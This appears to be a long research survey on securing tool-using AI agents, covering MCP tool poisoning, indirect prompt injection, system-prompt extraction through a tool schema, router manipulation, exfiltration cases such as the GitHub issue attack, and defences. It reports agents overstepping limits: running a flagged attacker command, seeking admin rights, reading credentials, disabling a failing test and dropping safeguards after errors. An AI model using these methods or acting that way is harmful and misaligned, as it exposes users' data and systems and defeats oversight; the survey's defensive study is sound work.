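Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tried to make six coding agents run an attacker's shell command. In each test, the user had connected a malicious MCP server and asked the agent to write a maze game. The attack had two parts:

1. The tool's description said that the tool belonged to the system's start-up routine and that the agent had to call it before doing anything else.
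2. The tool's result said that start-up was incomplete and told the agent to run a command, which would download and execute the attacker's program.

The study's revised version covers agent releases and models from 2025 and 2026. The researchers made up to ten attempts per combination of agent and model, and counted an attempt as successful if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command. With the older releases and models, the success rate was between 0.8 and 1.0 in 15 of 25 combinations. In these attacks, the poisoned tool's description served mainly to make the agent call the tool, and the tool's result then delivered the harmful instruction. The high rates therefore measure tool poisoning combined with ordinary indirect prompt injection. When the researchers put the whole attack in the description, every attempt failed in 18 of the 25 combinations.

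On the newer release of Claude Code, the rate was 0.0. By then Anthropic's models had changed, and so had the harness, which now showed the model only the tools' names at first instead of their full descriptions. Cursor had made the same change, but Cline and Windsurf had not. Comparing the four agents helps separate the effect of the newer models from that of the harness change. Each cell gives the success rates for two Claude models, which are Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in the "older models" columns and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the last column.

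| Agent | Newer release shows only names | Older release, older models | Newer release, older models | Newer release, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | 0.6; 0.7 | 0.0; 0.0 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Cursor | Yes | 1.0; 1.0 | 0.1; 0.2 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Cline | No | 1.0; 1.0 | 0.9; 1.0 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Windsurf | No | 0.6; 0.9 | 0.5; 1.0 | 0.0; 0.0 |

In Claude Code and Cursor, most or all of the drop came with the new release, before the models changed. In Cline and Windsurf, the new release made little difference, and the attack stopped working only with the new models. Either change alone was enough, or nearly enough, to stop this attack. The newer Claude Code has both, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The researchers did not switch the names-only display on and off within one release, so other changes in the new releases may also have helped.

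Xie and colleagues call the names-only design the decisive defence and say that agents without it remain exposed whatever model they use. Their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro support the claim that the design is decisive. With that model, the attack succeeded in every attempt on Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but in only 30% of attempts on Cursor. However, the attack never succeeded with the newer Claude models on Cline and Windsurf, which contradicts the claim that the choice of model makes no difference to whether agents without the design are exposed.

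Zero successes in ten attempts is also weak evidence of immunity, because at the 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. A maze game doesn't require any outside tool, so an agent that sees only tool names has no reason to open the malicious description. An attacker might still get the agent to read it by giving the tool a name that suits the user's task.

#### Other weaknesses in the coding agents

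The older version of Claude Code used a separate guard model to check commands. The guard flagged the attacker's command as an injection, but the harness only passed the warning to the main model, which classified it as a false alarm and ran the command. The attack would have failed if the harness had blocked the flagged command itself.

The researchers also used a tool's schema to extract the agents' hidden system prompts, which helped them tailor the attack. They offered a tool with an argument called `note` and specified that it should contain the system prompt. Models that refused to reveal the prompt in conversation often wrote it into the argument. The schema contained no command to ignore earlier instructions, so a filter that looks for such commands would find nothing. In most of the combinations tested on the deployed agents, this method recovered at least as much of the prompt as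 any other.

Two scanners that inspect a tool's description and behaviour detected the start-up attack on all six agents. But Xie and colleagues hadn't tried to disguise the attack, so the result doesn't show how well the scanners would do against a more careful attacker.

### Attacks in text and attacks in code

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that the model can read with attacks that it can't. The researchers built 800 attacks, 200 of each of four kinds. Two kinds used text, in tool results or in tool descriptions. The other two used code, in a tool or in a skill, which here means a downloaded package of instructions and scripts. They tested eight open-weight models in eight harnesses.

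Code hidden in tools was the most reliable attack, succeeding in at least 90% of tasks in 54 of the 64 combinations of model and harness. The model never sees the hidden code and so cannot refuse it, which means the attack's success depends largely on whether the agent calls the tool. The lowest rates mostly reflect agents that failed at their tasks. In the Hermes harness, for example, the attack succeeded in only 21.5% of tasks with Nemotron 3 Nano, but the agent met only about 10% of the tasks' requirements, so it presumably seldom ran the malicious tool.

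The text attacks varied much more. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in the OpenCode harness with two models. In the "text check", a model looks for planted instructions in descriptions and results and adds a warning. In the "code check", an agent inspects and repairs the code of tools and skills before the task starts.

| Where the attack is | GLM-5.2: no defence | Text check | Code check | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: no defence | Text check | Code check |
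|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 90.0% | 29.5% | 90.5% |
| Tool description | 36.5% | 23.5% | 37.0% | 90.5% | 61.0% | 91.0% |
| Code in a skill | 34.0% | 40.0% | 3.5% | 94.5% | 89.5% | 5.0% |
| Code in a tool | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

GLM-5.2 resisted planted text far better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but neither model protected against malicious tool code. Each check worked much better on the kind of attack it was designed for. An agent that installs third-party tools would need both checks, although Fu and colleagues did not test them together. The code check also requires the tool's code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide.

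The rates for text attacks are high partly because the researchers refined each attack, with up to 18 attempts, against three of the eight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three and GLM-5.2 was not, which may explain some of the difference between their rates. When the researchers later refined the attacks against GLM-5.2 as well, more of them succeeded.

A test harness that checks only an agent's tool calls can easily miss attacks in a tool's code. Fu and colleagues monitored files and other parts of the system throughout each run, then repeated the evaluation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro using only the record of tool calls. The measured success rate for malicious tool code fell from 100% to zero, because an agent calls a malicious `track_parcel` the same way it calls a harmless one.

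### Routers and large catalogues

A model's context can hold only a limited number of tool descriptions. In tests by Rai, definitions for 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens per turn, and with 2,000 tools the agent could not run because the definitions no longer fitted. Large catalogues therefore need a search function or a router.

A short list of tools limits what a misled agent can do. In Rai's pilot, described earlier, no injection succeeded when a router had left the agent with two or three tools. But the router chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes the descriptions can influence the choice. Rai added one malicious tool to the catalogue and tested it with three different descriptions. A router built from an ordinary prompted language model included the tool in all 39 tasks when its description contained "ALWAYS select this tool for every task", and in none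 with either of the two softer descriptions.

Rai also tested a router that scores each tool separately on whether the task needs it. With the "ALWAYS" wording, the router selected the malicious tool in 62% of tasks. This suggests that scoring tools separately limits the damage somewhat, though a malicious tool that is selected in most tasks is still a serious problem. The tests recorded only whether the tool reached the agent, not whether the agent called it.

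The experiment used a single malicious tool, and Rai calls it exploratory. It also doesn't show that polite wording is safe. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes an attacker without access to the victim's agent who refines a tool's description on a substitute agent until the description reads like an honest one but makes that agent select the tool more often. The attacker then publishes the tool in an open directory. A filter that looks for words like "ALWAYS" would not detect the description.

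The protection can also lapse when the router makes a mistake that no attacker caused. In Rai's system, a first search narrowed the catalogue before the router chose tools. This search found every tool a task needed in at most 65% of tasks with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. When a tool was missing, the agent could search the full catalogue, including any tools the router had left out. This kind of fallback helps the agent complete its task, but the short list then doesn't limit which tools the agent can reach.

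A router's tool list therefore protects an agent only if the router is sound and the agent cannot bypass it. Rai advises against treating a router's output as an authorisation. For example, if the shop doesn't want its agent to use `send_email` while handling complaints, the harness has to refuse the call even if the router has offered the tool.

### Combinations that allow theft

Tools that work as described can still be dangerous in combination. In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read content from untrusted sources and send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities.

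The shop could mark each of its tools accordingly.

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Yes, names and addresses | Yes, delivery notes | No |
| `refund_order` | No | No | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes, in the page's address |

No single tool has all three properties, but `get_order` and `send_email` have them together. So do `get_order` and `fetch_page`, although both seem only to read. Let pᵢ, uᵢ and oᵢ be true if tool i reads private data, reads untrusted text or sends data out. The agent is exposed if

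(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙ) ∧ (u₁ ∨ … ∨ uₙ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ)

where ∨ means "or". This makes combinations easier to review than they may seem. Rai's 42 tools form 11,480 different sets of three, but a reviewer needs to answer only three questions about each tool, or 126 in all. The harness can then combine the answers whenever someone adds a tool. The answers describe what the tools are supposed to do, so malicious code can make them wrong. A tracking tool that secretly copies files has all three properties' effect by itself, without the model taking part.

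#### The GitHub case

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated the trifecta with the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-sharing site. A user had a public repository and several private ones, and had connected an assistant through a token that gave access to all of them. An attacker filed an issue (a public problem report) in the public repository and used it to request more information about the author from the author's other repositories.

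The user told the assistant to look at the open issues. The assistant read the attacker's text, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

As in the Supabase demonstration, one server supplied everything the attack needed, and the token permitted each call. Fixing a bug in one of the tools would not have helped. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the theft, but it would also have kept the assistant from working on private code. Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session, so the user can still work on all of them in separate sessions.

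#### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

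The last property is broader than the trifecta's because it includes changes as well as messages. Suppose the shop's agent has only `get_order` and `refund_order`. It cannot send out customer records, so the trifecta does not apply. But it has all three properties in Meta's rule, because it reads strangers' text, sees private data and moves money. The shop would need to supervise it, even though the worst likely result is a refund to the wrong customer. Neither rule distinguishes tools by how much damage they can do, so `refund_order` and `bash` both count as tools that change something.

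An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If it reads web pages and can delete files, it may delete them on instructions an attacker has put in a page, even if it has no access to private data. Willison objected when Meta's original diagram labelled this combination "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Meta's rule also allows an agent to change its properties by starting a new session with an empty context. For example, the shop's agent could summarise complaints in one session and issue refunds in another. This works only if no untrusted text carries over. A summary of a complaint or a note in the agent's stored memory may contain the attacker's instruction.

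### Function calling compared with MCP

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks succeeded less often with MCP than with plain function calling, even though MCP brings in descriptions and code from third parties. Across 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models, the success rates were 62.59% with MCP and 73.5% with function calling.

The overall figures conceal opposite results for two kinds of attack.

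| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for example through prompt injection | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software, for example through altered arguments | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

The overall rates are close to the plain averages of the two rows above them, so they depend on giving both kinds of attack about equal weight. If w is the share of attacks aimed at the model, the two designs come out equal when

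59w + 87.98(1 − w) = 68.28w + 57(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.77. If more than 77% of the attacks that a company faces target the model, MCP has the higher success rate. Nothing in the study indicates what the true share is.

Many of the attacks on the surrounding software also assume an attacker who already has considerable access. Some intercept the traffic between the agent and the model's provider and change the list of tools. An attacker who can do that is a serious problem with either design. But the threat that most clearly distinguishes MCP is a third party who writes the tool descriptions and can change them later. A comparison that gives both designs equivalent tools does not measure how often that happens.

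The paper is also inconsistent about simple attacks, which use one method against one target. One passage gives 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which makes function calling's figure the higher one. The researchers used default configurations and hosted the models with two cloud providers. The providers' function-calling systems differed from each other in some of the same ways that function calling differed from MCP.

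The study supports the narrower conclusion that the way developers connect tools affects which attacks work. It cannot show that either design is safer in general, especially because an MCP harness still uses function calling to get the model's requests. A fairer test would use the same tools and credentials in both designs and vary only who writes the descriptions.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

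*MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 kinds of attack on three platforms and found that attacks on the protocol side, including intercepting traffic between client and server, succeeded every time. The paper concluded that MCP had no security mechanisms of its own against such attacks and relied entirely on its implementers for protection.

The July 2026 revision removed sessions. Previously, a server could give each client a session identifier and use it to recognise later requests, so an attacker who stole the identifier could pose as the client if the server checked nothing else. Each request must now be self-contained. Some of the risk remains because servers can still create identifiers for their own purposes, such as one for a shopping basket.

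The revision also tightened the login procedure. Clients now check which login service a response came from, which makes it harder for a dishonest service to obtain a code meant for another. Requests sent over the web repeat the tool's name in a header, outside the main message, and servers reject requests where the header and message name different tools. A company can therefore block a particular tool at its network gateway without reading the whole message, but it still has to read the arguments to block payments to a particular recipient.

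These changes protect the connection between client and server, but they do not affect what the model reads. A server that follows every rule of the protocol can still supply a poisoned description or the tools that complete a trifecta.

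## Which tool a model picks when a narrower one would do

An agent may call a more powerful tool than its task needs even when nobody tries to mislead it. If the shop gives its agent `refund_order` for ordinary refunds and `pay_refund` for exceptions, the agent may use `pay_refund` for ordinary refunds too.

An agent given `refund_order` can still do everything `pay_refund` allows unless `pay_refund` is removed. Offering the narrower tool can reduce how often the agent makes calls that are easy to get wrong or hijack, but only if the model chooses it.

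### Over-privileged selection

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, define over-privileged tool selection as follows. For a task x, let S(x) be the set of tools that could each complete it alone, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. At step i, Uᵢ(x) is the part of S(x) that the agent has not yet ruled out. If the agent calls tool aᵢ, the choice is over-privileged when

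p(t) < p(aᵢ) for some t ∈ Uᵢ(x)

In words, the agent has used a more privileged tool while a less privileged one could still have done the job.

Privilege here covers the rights a tool runs with, how many people or records it affects, how long its changes last, how much data it exposes and whether it skips safety checks. It is closer to a tool's authority than to its level of abstraction. In one test scenario, the agent has to change an employee's reporting manager. `update_hris_manager_field` does this through the normal personnel system, while `direct_db_manager_override` writes to the database and bypasses that system's checks. Both tools do one fixed thing, so a model's choice between them doesn't show how it would choose between a narrow function and a shell.

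### ToolPrivBench

In June 2026 Yang and colleagues released ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 such scenarios from eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario offers three narrower tools and three broader ones, any of which can complete the task. The simulated tools return prewritten responses. The first call to each narrower tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The broader tools work the first time. The agent has up to five turns, and a scenario counts as over-privileged if the agent calls a broader tool before it has tried all three narrower ones.

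Six of the eleven models tested chose a broader tool than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Most models chose tools with administrator rights, or tools that skipped safety checks, more often than tools that affected more people or records than the user had mentioned. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42.4% for administrator rights, 45.7% for skipped safety checks and 13.1% for affecting more people or records.

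Models switched to broader tools more often as failures accumulated. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool as its first call in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The rate rose faster than the counts, because fewer runs reached the later stages. At most 526 runs reached the last stage without a broader call, so GPT-5.2 switched in at least 6.7% of those, compared with 0.9% at the first choice.

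In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and added a condition in which every tool worked the first time. Without failures, Qwen3-8B called a broader tool in 8.1% of scenarios and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With failures, they called one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%, respectively. So when both a narrower and a broader tool are available, these two models usually use the narrower one as long as it works. The researchers did not run the condition without failures on the five models they reached through a cloud service, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

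The rerun also gives reasons to be cautious about interpreting a single model's rate. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original test but 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again had a very low rate, 1.5%, but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It typically tried each narrower tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the user to get the work done some other way.

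### Whether switching after a failure is a mistake

A person who gets an error from one system often tries another, and that may be the right choice. The model cannot know that a second call will succeed. If all three narrower tools depend on the same service and two fail, the third probably will too. The benchmark's ordinary instructions also allow the model to try other tools when one fails.

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out good reasons for switching to a broader tool. They kept a tool only if two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both judged from its description that it could complete the task alone. Two people with experience in AI safety then checked every remaining scenario and discarded those in which a narrower tool was insufficient. The errors had to be temporary and unrelated to permissions, so that they would not suggest a need for more rights. The researchers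 also rejected descriptions that made the narrower tools look weak.

These checks show that the narrower tools could do the job, but not that the model had enough information to know it. Still, in some cases the model clearly didn't need the broader tool. When Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a course, the narrower tool returned an error with the message "Please retry the request." Instead of retrying, the model called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which bypassed the enrolment rules. Even if the narrower tool had been down for hours, the model could have told the user, and a routine enrolment could have waited.

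In another respect, the measure is lenient because it does not count a call to a broader tool after all three narrower tools have failed once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 called a broader tool before all three had failed in only 18.0% of scenarios, but called one at some point in 87.3%. The first figure is more informative if three failures justify switching, and the second if the agent should retry or stop.

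The use of simulated tools also leaves some doubt about the results. Real tools fail in more varied ways, and a real agent can wait ten minutes before trying again. Yang and colleagues simulated the tools for safety and to make sure that all six were sufficient, and they list the simulation as a limitation.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real code repositories in containers and tried to distinguish sensible persistence from unreasonable persistence. They added obstacles to programming tasks that an agent could solve. Some obstacles cleared after a retry, while others needed a person to fix them. For those that needed a person, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it was not allowed to change. By the fifth step, the system had blocked both its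 edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent then tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, and it disabled the failing test.

Across eight models, about a third of the runs that needed outside help continued until the 80-step limit. When agents had no tool for asking a person for help, 3.89% of these runs included an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, after the agent had enough evidence to stop. These requests show agents trying to gain more rights after a failure in a working environment, though much less often than in ToolPrivBench, where the broader tool is available and always works. They are not over-privileged selection as defined above, because no narrower tool could have finished the task.

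Other studies test whether agents take actions the user did not ask for during harmless programming tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test can hide this behaviour if its prompt states which actions are allowed. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that removing that statement in the study raised the rate for Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it generates scenarios designed to provoke them, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

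### Broader tools that are easier to call

ToolPrivBench gives its narrower and broader tools similar capabilities and neutral descriptions. In practice, a broader tool is often more convenient. *FORTIS*, a benchmark released by Li, Yu and colleagues in May 2026, includes this difference in convenience and leaves out the failures. It covers e-mail, online shopping and files. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, from viewing information to bulk administration, and the model doesn't see the levels.

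In the first part, ten models each received 600 requests and had to choose one of 20 skills (here, written guides to a kind of task) for each request. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4), where failure meant choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary or giving no usable answer. In the second part, for each of 1,543 requests, the model received a suitable skill, including its written limits, and had to choose from all the tools in that field. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) to 66.6% (GPT-5.4).

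These rates count both over-privileged choices and failures to give a usable answer. In the second part, GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, partly because it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests. Its rate of over-privileged choices was the lowest of the ten models, at 43.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's was the highest, at 61.2%.

The researchers describe three patterns. The last column gives the range of the ten models' failure rates on requests designed to test each pattern.

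| Pattern | Request | Narrower choice | Model's choice | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the tool with fewer arguments | Count unread e-mails | `count_in_folder`, with a folder and an account | `inbox_summary()`, with no arguments | 75.0–97.8% |
| Using one broad tool for several targets | Find "budget" in Sent and Drafts | Two searches, one per folder | `unified_search`, which covers every folder and account | 12.2–68.0% |
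| Treating a missing optional feature as permission to go broader | Send an urgent e-mail with high priority | `compose_and_send`, which has no priority setting | `smart_send`, which has one | 71.1–96.0% |

On plain requests, where the narrower tools were the obvious choice, the failure rates were between 4.5% and 50.9%.

The size of these rates is open to question. In the last example, the user asked for high priority, which the narrower tool could not set. Li and colleagues regard the priority flag as presentation and think the agent should send the message without it and mention the limitation. They also put `inbox_summary`, which only reads, at the same level as `mass_send`. In the second part, they count an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference answer, even if the extra call is harmless. On online shopping, no model matched the reference answer in more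 than 2.2% of cases. The researchers attribute this to the heavy overlap between the tools, but the reference answers could also be too strict. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 requests from the whole benchmark and agreed on 96.5%.

FORTIS still offers a plausible reason why models would choose a broad tool when nothing has gone wrong, which is that the broad tool can be more convenient to call. A tool's designer can change that. For example, the harness could fill in the account and the usual folder, so that `count_in_folder` would need no more arguments than `inbox_summary`. In the shop, the narrower tool is already more convenient, because `refund_order` needs one argument and `pay_refund` needs three. FORTIS didn't run the chosen tools, so it can't show how the models would have continued after seeing a result.

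### Losing safeguards while recovering from an error

Sometimes the less privileged route includes a safeguard that the alternative lacks. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether agents keep such safeguards when part of a workflow fails. It tested seven models in an environment with working file, upload and database tools. Each task required a protective step, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it or checking access before querying a database.

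In some runs, the researchers made the protective step fail temporarily. They assume an attacker causes the fault, for example by using up the request limit of a shared scanning service. But the attacker gives the agent no instructions, and an ordinary outage could produce the same error.

When faults targeted the protective step, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When faults were placed at random, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because they encountered fewer of the faults. Agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that checked only the result would have counted those 39 as successes.

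Even without any fault, agents skipped a safeguard in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%), compared with 49.4% of runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its own. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs with one injected failure, 16 of 36 with two and 20 of 36 with three, but Qwen Plus did not drop it more often as failures increased.

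In 68 runs of a follow-up test, agents attempted unprotected operations even after a verification tool had correctly told them that the protection was missing. Ma and colleagues then added a check outside the model that refused such operations. In 864 further runs, all 97 cases of lost protection occurred without the check. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks if the check only refused the operation, but 21 of 33 if it also explained which requirements remained and how to meet them. A harness that blocks a broad tool can likewise improve the agent's next choice by naming the narrower one.

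### Instructions, labels and a way to ask for help

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to prefer narrower tools. Yang and colleagues told it to follow the principle of least privilege and avoid tools with elevated rights unless necessary. If a call failed, it was to retry or use another tool with the same level of privilege. They found that the instruction helped, but less after several calls had failed.

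Parkinson and colleagues tested a similar instruction and added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". In each table cell, the first figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent called a broader tool too early, and the second is the share it completed without using a broader tool.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
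| Qwen3-8B | 56.6%; 6.4% | 29.8%; 11.0% | 40.6%; 5.0% | 16.2%; 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%; 18.8% | 9.9%; 39.5% | 19.1%; 21.5% | 2.9%; 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%; 5.5% | 3.9%; 19.9% | 5.5%; 14.2% | 1.7%; 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%; 50.9% | 1.5%; 68.9% | 2.4%; 52.4% | 0.0%; 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%; 11.9% | 0.7%; 30.0% | 1.1%; 14.7% | 0.9%; 20.0% |

The figures for early calls to broader tools overstate how well the remedies work. With the instruction, Qwen3-8B called a broader tool early in about half as many scenarios, but the share in which it used one at some point barely changed, from 70.4% to 71.7%. It mostly tried the other narrower tools first and then switched to a broader one anyway. Labels alone had a similar effect on most models. Qwen3.5-397B did improve with both remedies, using a broader tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%.

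As a control, the researchers replaced the privilege labels with irrelevant notes about response time. The notes did not produce the same improvement, so the content of the labels matters. However, the labels in the main test always separated the narrower tools from the broader ones, and labels in a real catalogue would contain mistakes. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomized 30% of the cost figures. A model that follows wrong labels would presumably follow dishonest ones too, so the shop should not let the operator of an outside MCP server write its own labels.

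Chen and colleagues tried a different remedy, giving agents a tool named `escalate_to_human` that ends the run and sends a request for help. The tool reduced the share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after it had enough evidence from 3.89% to 0.68%, and the share that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The benefit depended on the model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. Some agents also asked for help with problems that a retry would have solved.

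### Further training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to choose narrower tools. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, an existing method for this kind of training, to two models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of selecting over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, that rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

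The researchers then trained models to prefer narrower tools. Each model first learned from written examples and then practised on new scenarios, receiving a reward for each run. The basic reward was 1 for completing the task with narrower tools only, 0.3 for using a broader tool after trying all the narrower ones, and −1 for using a broader tool too early. Other runs, such as those that failed, received 0.1.

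After this training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The rate after training was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons before acting. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than two percentage points, but Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points on a test of tool selection.

The practice scenarios did not overlap with the test scenarios, but they followed the same script, in which each narrower tool fails once and then works. A model could therefore improve partly by learning that a second attempt always succeeds. Tu and Tu (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks in a working command-line and MCP environment, where software compared the authority each run used with what the task needed. On new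 tasks in that environment, the share of runs that succeeded but used too much authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On ToolPrivBench, the training alone made almost no difference.

| Training | Over-privileged selection without an instruction | With a least-privilege instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| 400 further tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

Half of the 400 further tasks imitated ToolPrivBench, with temporary failures and convenient tools that had more privileges than the task needed. The model improved only after practising on such situations, and it improved most when the prompt also stated the rule. The extra practice hardly changed the results on FORTIS, where the trained model still chose an over-privileged skill in almost half of the skill-selection requests.

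## Permissions, sandboxes and approvals outside the model

Instructions and training make a model less likely to request a dangerous tool call, but the call stays available. Limits outside the model remove the call or restrict what it can do. The harness, the operating system or the service behind a tool enforces these limits, so they hold even when an attacker has completely misled the model.

The harness first determines which tools the model is given, then checks whether its rules allow the call the model outputs. An allowed call carries a credential, and the code that executes it can reach certain files and networks. For the riskiest calls, the harness waits for a person's approval before running them.

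### Five levels of least privilege

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, applies the principle of least privilege at five levels. The last column shows how the shop might apply it.

| Level | What it limits | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | Only `get_order` while the agent reads a complaint |
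| Invocation | Whether this step needs this tool | No refund before the agent has looked up the order |
| Argument | Which values the call may contain | Order 1042, at most €60, to the original card |
| Data | How much of a result the model receives | The order's status without the customer's address |
| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | An agent that summarises complaints cannot issue refunds |

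The data level works differently from the others, because a model cannot leak an address that it never received.

Delegation is the hardest level to review. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that checking permissions one at a time misses what several agents can do together. Suppose one of the shop's agents can write notes on orders but cannot pay anyone, and another reads those notes and issues refunds. An attacker who misleads the first agent may be able to move money through the second. Parisel proposes a graph with an arrow from one agent to another when two conditions are met. The first agent must be able to write something that the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Their combined permissions must also span more of the company than a threshold allows. An arrow marks a connection worth reviewing, but it does not prove that an attack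 would work.

Surapani and colleagues also compare six places to enforce limits, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the request. A guard beside the model has more information about the task, but a call can bypass it by taking another path. The service is much harder to bypass, but it often can identify only whose credential the request carries. The shop's payment service, for example, receives a valid token and a request for €60, with no sign that a stranger's e-mail prompted it. The survey therefore recommends checks at several of these places.

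### Offering only the tools the next step needs

Iyer and Babu limit the tool inventory with risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted check has authorised it. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisations it needs. For instance, `send_email` requires the fact `recipient_confirmed`.

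Before each step, the harness does the following:

1. It searches for sequences of tools that lead from the facts established so far to the user's goal.
2. It picks the sequence with the lowest score. Each tool adds 1 to the score, plus its risk weight multiplied by a setting, λ.
3. It takes the tools in that sequence that could run next and removes any risky tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool remains, it offers one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

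If F is the set of tools that could run next and s the set of established facts, the model sees

V = { t ∈ F : ρ(t) = low or α(t) ⊆ s }

where ρ(t) is the risk level of tool t and α(t) the set of authorisations it needs.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, their own set of simulated office tasks, with seven models including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They ran 240 attack trials per model. Each model called the attacker's high-risk tool in 25% of trials with a simpler filter that showed the next useful tool regardless of risk, and in none with gating. Under both methods, every model completed all the tasks that required an authorised high-risk action. Gating raised average token use per task by 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456, because the agent sometimes had to take an extra confirmation step. In a simulated count, showing the full catalogue of about 100 tools would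 use roughly 22 times as many tokens as gating.

All seven models had identical results because of how the researchers built the test. In 20 of the 80 tasks, a dangerous tool offered a shortcut to the goal. The simpler filter exposed that tool to the model, while gating hid it. The test shows that gating works as designed, but not how many real attacks it would stop. Iyer and Babu call the lack of an independent benchmark the most important gap in their evidence.

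The protection also works only if the harness refuses calls to hidden tools and text from outside can never establish an authorisation. When the researchers let planted text set the authorisation fact, the share of successful attacks returned to 25%. The setting λ matters too, because at 0.5 the search kept choosing short routes through tools that it could not yet show, and half of the tasks that needed an authorisation failed.

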